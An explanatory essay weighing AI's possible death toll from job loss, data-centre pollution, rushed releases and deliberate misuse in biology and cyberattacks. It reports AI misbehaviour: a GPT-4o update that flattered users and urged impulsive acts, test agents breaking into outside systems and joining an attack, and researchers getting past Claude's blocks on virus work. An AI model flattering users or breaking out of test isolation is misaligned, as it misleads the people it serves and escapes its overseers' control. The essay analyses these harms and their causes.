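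Industrial robots are a closer comparison with AI. *Death by Robots?* (2022), by Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani, compared American counties in areas where factories installed many robots between 1993 and 2007 with those in areas where they installed few. According to Penn LDI, the health economics institute where Venkataramani works, deaths from all causes rose substantially among men and women aged 45 to 54, with overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributing. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men of that age, and nearly four per 100,000 women. These figures include people who never worked in a factory, so they also capture the harm when a town loses its main source of good jobs.

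*Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, a research brief by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien on the same question, reported that the harm seemed smaller where safety nets were more generous and communities closer-knit. If so, the number of deaths from automation depends partly on welfare policy, which governments can change without slowing AI.

Import competition had similar effects. In 2000 the United States permanently gave up the threat of high tariffs on Chinese goods. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) compared counties whose industries had relied heavily on that threat for protection with those whose industries had not. The more exposed counties lost more manufacturing jobs, and afterwards more of their residents died from suicide and related causes such as overdoses. The increase was concentrated among white men, who held many of the lost jobs. The causes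 are hard to separate because the exposed counties already had less educated populations and the opioid epidemic was spreading at the time.

### Why recessions can save lives

Other research seems to show the opposite. Christopher Ruhm (2000) compared American states from 1972 to 1991 and found that when a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about 0.5%. Suicides rose, but deaths from most other causes fell. Ruhm later found that the pattern had almost vanished by 2010.

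*Lives versus Livelihoods*, by Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, found the same effect, but stronger, in the Great Recession of 2007–2009. The paper compared areas of the United States that the recession hit hard with areas it hit lightly. A rise in unemployment as large as the recession's lowered the annual age-adjusted death rate by 2.3%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. The reductions were concentrated among people with no more than a high school education, the group one would expect a recession to hurt most.

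The two results are compatible because Sullivan and von Wachter compared workers who lost their jobs with workers who kept theirs, while Ruhm and Finkelstein compared whole populations, in which most people lost no job. Suppose a severe recession puts 25,000 people out of work in a city of a million where 9,000 people die each year. If 75 of those workers would have died that year anyway and their death rate doubles, 75 more die. If the city's total deaths nevertheless fall by 2.3%, or about 207, then deaths among everyone else must have fallen by about 280, which more than offsets the deaths caused by job loss.

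About three-quarters of the reduction in deaths came from elderly people, few of whom had jobs to lose, according to a summary of *Lives Versus Livelihoods*. The working-paper version, *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024), attributes the fall mainly to the side effects of a less busy economy, of which cleaner air was an important one. The robot study's most striking results, by contrast, concern people aged 45 to 54. An area could easily see more deaths in that group and fewer among pensioners.

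This weakens the case for faster AI development. If AI displaces workers while the economy booms, factories and roads stay busy, so the displaced workers would bear the extra risk of death that Sullivan and von Wachter measured, and the air would get no cleaner. Finkelstein and colleagues' result implies that a boom causes some deaths in the short run, although growth in poor countries almost certainly saves lives in the long run.

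### Has AI displaced workers so far?

AI has not displaced workers on a large scale, at least in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that can be followed from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the 20% of jobs most exposed to AI.

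Young workers are the exception. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same jobs show no comparable gap.

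AI may not be the only cause, or a cause at all. Employers in exposed fields such as software hired heavily when borrowing was cheap, and then interest rates rose. Exposed jobs are also easier to do from home, and graduates hold more of them, so anything that hurt remote workers or graduates would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of jobs with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25.

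| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
| Interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Working from home | 15 points lower |
| Share of graduates | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower, and not statistically different from zero |

Among the other explanations for the employment gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, education most weakens the case that AI caused it. But controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap had also started to open before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and it looks smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

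Some evidence does suggest that AI is the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

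Other studies have found little or no harm to workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that using chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that American sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs through 2024. It also cites Tucker, who found less hiring of young workers but also signs that some of the decline began before ChatGPT. These results need not conflict. Workers under 26 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a sector can grow while its youngest applicants struggle to find jobs.

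We can't tell from this evidence how many people have died. The Pennsylvanian men lost jobs they had held for years, whereas the gap among young Americans arose because companies hired fewer of them. Companies have not dismissed young workers in exposed jobs more often. The closest evidence is a study by Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter (2020) of people who entered the American labour market during the early 1980s recession. From their late thirties on, these people died at higher rates than those who had started work in better years. If AI is having a similar effect on young graduates now, most of the resulting deaths would come in the 2040s, and an estimate covering only ten years would miss them.

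### Why the speed of displacement matters

Slower job losses harm fewer people, even if the same jobs disappear in the end, because more workers retire before their jobs are cut. The table uses a hypothetical occupation with a million workers spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, so 25,000 retire each year. AI halves the number of jobs, and employers hire nobody new in the meantime. Each displaced worker is assumed to lose 1.5 years of life, which is Sullivan and von Wachter's estimate for a worker displaced at 40.

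| Time taken to halve the jobs | Workers who retire | Workers who lose their jobs | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 125,000 | 375,000 | about 560,000 |
| 10 years | 250,000 | 250,000 | 375,000 |
| 20 years | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining is also easier when people have time for it. A 30-year-old accountant who sees the change coming can become a nurse over several years. That is much harder if her whole profession has to find new work at once, because colleges lack places and nearby employers have just hired her former colleagues.

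When jobs disappear slowly, some of the harm does shift to young people, who can't find openings while employers wait for older staff to retire. Payroll data for jobs exposed to AI roughly fit this pattern so far. A 22-year-old who has to choose a different career is harmed, though probably less than a 50-year-old who loses the only one he has had.

For ten million workers instead of one million, halving the jobs in five years rather than ten would lead to the loss of about 1.9 million more life-years. In the growth calculation, a year's delay led to 250,000 child deaths at the most optimistic growth rate and 9,000 at Acemoglu's. At seventy life-years per child, that is about 17.5 million or 0.6 million life-years. These estimates are crude, and a year's delay is not the same change as a transition that takes five years longer, but they suggest that the answer depends mostly on which growth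 estimate is right and whether poor countries share in the growth.

A pause would only delay job losses unless it also slowed the pace at which companies replace workers. If developers stopped for a year and companies then adopted AI just as fast as they would have done, the same number of people would lose their jobs a year later. The year's warning would help workers who acted on it, and governments could use it to strengthen unemployment insurance. Limiting the speed of progress would help more, and so would slower adoption by employers, although slow adoption in hospitals delays cures.

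### Deaths from powering data centres

Data centres use a lot of electricity, and power stations that burn coal or gas emit nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. In the air these gases form fine particles (PM2.5), which cause heart and lung disease when people breathe them in. Researchers estimate the resulting deaths from how much power the data centres use, which power stations supply it, where the wind carries the pollution, and how much a given rise in particles increases the death rate. All the figures come from models because individual deaths can't be traced to a data centre.

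Musto reported the estimate that first got wide attention in an article for The Independent, *Air pollution caused by AI tech could lead to 1,300 U.S. deaths*. It came from a paper then called *The Unpaid Toll*, since revised and renamed *Health-Informed Computing*. In the current version, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate 433 deaths from American data centres in 2023, and between 705 and 1,262 in 2028, depending on how fast the industry grows. They assume that each data centre draws on the average mix of power stations in its region, and that backup diesel generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. Their projections also use pollution rules as they stood in May 2018, so later changes could move the 2028 figures either way.

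In November 2026, MIT researchers published a higher estimate for 2023 of about 650 early deaths, 513 from fine particles and 137 from smog, according to Discover Magazine's *Data Centers May Be Linked to Hundreds of Premature Deaths*. They used a model of more than 10,000 generators to work out, hour by hour, which ones run harder because of data centres. Death rates were highest in places like Iowa and Kansas, far from the main clusters of data centres in Virginia and Texas, partly because older plants elsewhere supply some of the extra power. Qubit's *Az adatközpontok légszennyezése nem ott szedi az áldozatait, ahol a szerverek állnak* (2026) notes that the model assumes data centres use the same amount of power at every hour of the day.

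A third estimate comes from *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), which puts the damage from data centres' electricity in 2025 at $24.6 billion. About $20 billion of that is from greenhouse gases, whose harm comes mostly after the next decade. The other $4.6 billion is from local air pollution, equivalent to about 460 deaths at the roughly $10 million per death that Muller uses.

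So three methods give between about 430 and 650 American deaths a year from the whole data-centre industry. Muller uses an estimate that AI accounts for about 15% of data centres' energy, which would make AI responsible for perhaps 65 to 100 of those deaths. AI's share is growing. If AI caused all of the growth in Han and colleagues' faster scenario, it would account for about 900 deaths in 2028. The estimates cover only the United States, and data centres in countries that burn more coal may well do more harm per unit of electricity.

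*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) calculates that all the data centres announced for completion by 2030 would together use 2,086 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times the high projection for 2028. The paper treats this total as an upper limit because many of the projects will never be built. At Han and colleagues' death rate per unit of electricity, that much electricity use would cause about 4,500 deaths a year.

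Choosing where computing happens could reduce its harm to health. Han and colleagues simulated one technology company moving its computing between its existing sites according to health costs, and those costs fell by about a quarter, although the simulation let each site run up to 50% more work than usual. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also conclude that encouraging companies to build in cleaner places would do little, because about 97% of the projected growth in pollution comes from the amount of building rather than its location. However, they measured how much companies' current plans shift data centres towards dirtier or cleaner grids, which doesn't show how much a deliberate shift could help.

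Building data centres quickly adds pollution that the MIT estimate leaves out. Vesti.bg's *Центрове за данни са свързани със стотици смъртни случаи* quotes Noelle Selin, the study's senior author, as saying that many data centres now build their own power plants, which her team did not count. They do this because a grid connection can take years. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to study the gas turbines in Mississippi that power Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Nitrogen dioxide above the site was about 50% higher from April to July 2026 than in the same months of the previous two years.

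Qiang and colleagues estimate that the data centre's turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect death rates. More than 80% of these deaths happen outside Mississippi, whose regulators allowed the turbines to run as temporary equipment without the permit a power station needs. Nearly all the harm comes from units that lack a standard device for removing nitrogen oxides, so regulators could prevent most of these deaths by requiring it, without shutting down the data centre. Over thirty years, fitting the device to new turbines would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost.

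## Do shorter gaps between AI releases make each release more harmful?

Companies hurrying to power their data centres have run turbines without the usual pollution controls, and they might skip precautions with their models too. Expected harm per deployment is the average harm each time a company releases a model or updates one people already use. Total harm also depends on the number of releases and users, so it could rise every year even if companies became more careful.

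Leaving aside people who use a model to hurt others on purpose, the expected harm from one release is roughly

$$h = p \times u \times t \times s$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a serious fault gets past testing, $u$ is the number of people who use the model, $t$ is the number of days until the company fixes the fault, and $s$ is the average harm per user per day. Haste mainly affects $p$, while $u$ depends on how popular the product is.

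Suppose a company releases two models a year, each with a 4% chance of a serious fault. If it moves to four a year and the chance stays at 4%, each release is as harmful as before, but the expected number of serious faults per year doubles. If the chance falls to 3% because each new model differs less from the last, each release is safer, but the expected number still rises by half. Shorter gaps make each release more harmful only if they push the chance above 4% or leave faults in place for longer.

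Shorter gaps between releases could make each one more harmful in several ways. Testers may run out of time before they find a fault. Outside reviewers may lose even more time, since a company can give them access only once it has a model to test. Safeguards such as filters for dangerous requests have to fit the finished model, so a fixed launch date limits the time for building them too. And if the next model is nearly ready when complaints about the last one come in, its developers can make little use of them.

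However, releases can come closer together without developers spending less time on each model. If four teams each spend a year on a model and start three months apart, they will together release one every three months.

### How short the gaps and the tests have become

The time between new leading models has shrunk. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months. Epoch AI published the count in *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026.

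This count reflects competition more than haste. If four companies took turns in the lead, changing every seven weeks, each would need a new model only about every six months. The count also leaves out updates to existing models. OpenAI made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks.

Testing times provide more direct evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources attributed the cuts to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called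 the change "reckless" and said it was the time for more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The story's sources are anonymous and describe one company. Automated tests might also do in days some of the work that took people weeks in 2023, although the sources said the testing had become less thorough. The story gives no evidence that o3 harmed anyone as a result.

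Some safety documents have also appeared late. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, as an experimental model. It published the model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. People outside a company can't judge its tests until the document appears, though a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

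On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. By the company's account, it flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

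OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI thinks the combination weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests and with the small group of users who tried it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

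OpenAI doesn't cite lack of time as a cause of the problem. Another month of the same tests would probably have given the same good results, because the tests measured the wrong things. The company lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule that let testers' doubts stop a launch, and it promised to add both. More time might still have helped indirectly, because a company can more easily delay a launch over a few experts' unease when no rival is about to overtake it. OpenAI also planned an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers before some launches, which would lengthen the process a little.

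Nobody has published a figure for how many people the update hurt. The fault lasted less than a week but exposed an enormous number of people, which is a reason to keep $u$ separate from $p$. The same mistake in a product with 500,000 users would have done roughly a thousandth of the harm.

### Lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google event in May 2024. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024, had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI, mostly over its product's design.

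If the Raines are right about the testing, haste may have contributed. But they also blame design choices that encouraged their son to rely on the chatbot, and a company could make those choices on any schedule. A harm that builds up over months of conversation is also hard to find before release, even with six months of testing.

A count of suicides among chatbot users would not show whether chatbots raise the risk. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, so 500 million users would have about 45,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some chatbots may also talk people out of suicide. Evidence in a single case, such as the record of what the chatbot wrote, can be strong, but it doesn't show whether chatbots change the overall rate.

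### Agents that entered outside systems

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into computer systems outside their own companies. The best known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which helped change Amodei's mind about pacing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a hacking test had joined the attack, though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Those breaches went back to April.

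These OpenAI and Anthropic agents were being tested at the time, so the incidents don't count toward harm per deployment. More testing of the same kind would have made the incidents more likely. Haste could have contributed, because a company in a hurry has less time to check that a test is cut off from the outside world. But competitors had similar accidents in the same year, which might mean that they were all hurrying or that the whole industry isolated its tests badly. A slower industry could also have isolated its tests badly, and a pause would help with that only if companies used it to fix how they test.

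### Why counting incidents does not settle it

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from press reports, but they don't record how much people use AI, so a rise in incidents as releases speed up wouldn't show that each release does more harm. If a database lists 200 incidents one year and 400 the next while people use AI three times as much, the rate per use has fallen by a third. To estimate harm per release, researchers would need to know how many releases there were, how many people used each one, and how many people each incident harmed, since a single entry may describe harm to one person or to millions.

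Reporting also changes. Journalists look harder for AI stories when readers care about them, and a successful lawsuit encourages others to come forward. Medicine has the same problem, though its records are much better. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, reports of suspected harmful drug reactions in Canada rose from 4,663 in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011. Prescriptions only doubled, so reports per prescription rose more than fourfold. Yet the share of new drugs eventually withdrawn for safety reasons did not change. People may have got better at reporting reactions, or reviewers may have become less strict. The paper notes that internal government documents would be needed to tell which. For AI, the equivalent documents are the companies' own records of tests and complaints.

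### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug review comes closer to a natural experiment. Under agreements that followed the user-fee law of 1992, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for urgent ones. The deadline doesn't depend on whether the drug is dangerous. If rushing leads to mistakes, drugs approved shortly before the deadline should have more problems later.

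In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn reported a link between FDA approvals made soon before deadlines and later drug safety problems. The FDA replied that its own data differed and denied that deadlines affected safety, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It also pointed out errors in the study. That July, Carpenter published corrected figures for drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, while maintaining that the FDA's records contained errors too. The corrected figures appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

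| Drugs | Number | Later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning: first version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved near a deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| Others | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 others. The gap is ten percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 18), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It amounts to about nine extra problem drugs in 13 years.

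A harder objection is that reviewers may settle the easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline forces a decision. Those drugs would then be riskier however long the FDA took. Using a longer run of data and more measures of harm, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that decisions cluster just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspect that reviewers cut short the last stage, which covers the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. That would resemble an AI company finishing its safeguards in the final week before release. They also note that deadlines may do more good than harm, because patients get drugs sooner.

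Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli is an economist at the FDA, which has a stake in the answer. The three argued that Carpenter's team had left out obvious explanations for the pattern and still had clear errors in its data. After cleaning the data and controlling for other factors, they found that the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

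Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li looked for the effect of hurry where no official deadline exists. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), they found that regulators around the world approve a surge of drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. December accounts for almost 19% of approvals, more than double the average of the other months. The holiday surge comes before Lunar New Year in Asia and before Thanksgiving in America, a pattern that differences between the drugs can't easily explain. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported harms, including deaths, than other drugs for the same kinds of disease.

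They also tested other obvious explanations, but drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get an easy review. They roughly estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate depends on reports of harm, which are incomplete and more numerous for popular drugs. They also couldn't measure the benefits to patients, so if regulators are normally too cautious, even a careless rush might do good on balance.

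The gap between releases seems to matter less than whether testing is rushed. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, but *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh et al.) found no significant difference in the rate of the most serious warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. One likely reason is that the law's fees paid for more reviewers, so each drug could get as much attention in fewer months. An AI company could likewise test faster and just as well by hiring more testers. The complaint about OpenAI was that both the time and the resources for testing had fallen.

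More time before release would not catch every harm. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that the easily measured information in an FDA review generally did not predict which drugs would later prove dangerous, except for whether a drug already carried a serious warning or had gone through the faster priority route. Some harms may appear only once many people take the drug.

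On balance, the drug studies make it plausible that rushing the end of a review causes harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain. AI companies could do worse than the FDA, because they review their own products and earn money by launching them, while the FDA earns nothing from sales of the drugs it approves.

### The case for small, frequent releases

Developers often argue that frequent releases, an approach called iterative deployment, make AI safer. If some faults appear only in real use, it is better to find them in a slightly improved model than in one a year more advanced. A small change is also easier to trace and reverse. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o episode, writing that real use helps it spot problems its tests miss. It knew about one such problem within three days of the launch.

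In the formula, frequent releases can reduce $t$, because the company is watching and has a recent version to return to. They can also reduce $p$ if the company learns from each release before it makes the next. A slowdown that replaced six small steps with one large one might therefore make each release more dangerous.

The argument works best for faults that show up quickly. Flattery was obvious within days, but the Raines sued 15 months after GPT-4o first came out. If a new model took the lead in Epoch's index every seven weeks, the lead would change about nine times in 15 months. When releases are this frequent and a harm takes that long to surface, several more models may reach the public before anyone understands what the first one did.

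It also assumes that the company can withdraw a release. OpenAI restored its old model in a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and keep them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If that gap holds, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model may have only about four months before people can run something as capable on their own computers.

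Companies can get much of the benefit by releasing a model to a few users first, which keeps $u$ small while they learn. That works only if they measure the right thing. The people who tried OpenAI's update liked it, so their approval didn't reveal its problems. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partner organisations used it to find and fix bugs before the public had access. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI. That count doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and other tools may have found some of the bugs. But Anthropic was able to give its partners extra time by delaying the public release, without delaying the model itself.

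## How many deaths could deliberate misuse of AI cause?

Some people will use AI to hurt others on purpose, and a few may try to kill a great many. Such attacks are so rare that the death toll in an ordinary year is a poor guide to the danger. A better measure is the expected number of deaths, which multiplies the chance of an attack by the number of people it would kill. AI's net effect in a year is then roughly

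$$M = \Delta p \times D - V$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much AI raises the yearly chance of an attack, $D$ is the number of people an average attack would kill, and $V$ is the number of deaths that AI-aided defence prevents, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. If AI adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, it causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, though in most years no such attack happens. This count leaves out deaths caused by AI agents that break into computers without anyone asking them to, or by any loss of human control over AI.

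### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

The main fear in biology is that AI could give amateurs skills that used to take years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this by Active Site, a nonprofit. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves skills that someone would also need to build a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

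Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

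People with AI appeared to make more partial progress than people without it. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

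AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The study had only 57 participants. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

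One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people can't learn from text. Another is that the 2025 models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the conversations from the Active Site trial and found serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They think a new trial could find a larger effect. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the best experiment on this question tested AI that is now more than a year out of date.

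### People who already have the skills

Trained scientists may be a more immediate concern than amateurs. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that AI amplifies expertise people already have, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Digi24 also describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around the company's restrictions after it blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, so it is hard to judge the researchers' intentions from their requests alone.

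AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a model and how dangerous they think it is. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In one set of tests, participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without AI, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

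Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Zvi agrees, but complains that the company hasn't explained what score would have crossed it. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in reaching this conclusion. A model below the threshold may still help people make weapons that already exist.

Safeguards can also fail by accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months of its chats with contractors. The contractors may not have asked for anything dangerous.

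### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

There have been too few biological attacks to calculate the chance of another, so researchers ask experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts thought that would happen after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

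If those experts were right about what the test meant, the risk should by now be about five times their baseline. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a similar question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed the test. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The Active Site results had not yet come out, and the forecasters expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed in that trial, about five times the actual figure.

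Among the forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median forecast would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. The forecasts cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so misuse accounts for only part of the risk.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths, and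 stresses that all such forecasts are highly uncertain.

The Active Site trial found no sign that AI raised the success rate by ten percentage points, but it can't rule out a rise that large. At the top of its confidence interval, AI would have lifted the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial's tasks were also easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

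### How an attack on computers kills people

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. An attack on a hospital may cut staff off from patient records, scans and drug-dispensing systems. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Using records from Medicare, the public insurance that mostly covers people over 65, they compared patients already in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other hospitals.

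In the first week of a ransomware attack, hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients. Among patients already in hospital, deaths rose by 21% or 36%, depending on which hospitals were used for comparison. In the most severe attacks, which forced hospitals to turn ambulances away or delay care, deaths rose by 36–55%. The overall increase is 34–38% in the final version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

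The total number of deaths is small because few patients are in a hospital when it is attacked. The security company ThreatDown quotes the researchers' estimate that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or about 7 to 11 a year. Even that may slightly overstate the number of lives cut short. McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths when they counted everyone who died within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the patients might have died within weeks anyway.

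If AI made ransomware attacks ten times as common, and counting other patients and other countries raised the toll another tenfold, ransomware would kill about 700 to 1,100 people a year. That is more than the estimated yearly deaths from American data centres' pollution, but far fewer than one bad epidemic would kill.

A coordinated attack could kill many more people than this sum. In the study, nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the death rate among their own patients did not rise. If attackers disabled every hospital in a region at once, or the region's electricity supply, there would be nowhere to send patients. No data exist for estimating how many people would die.

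AI's ability to carry out such attacks has grown very quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures the length of security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

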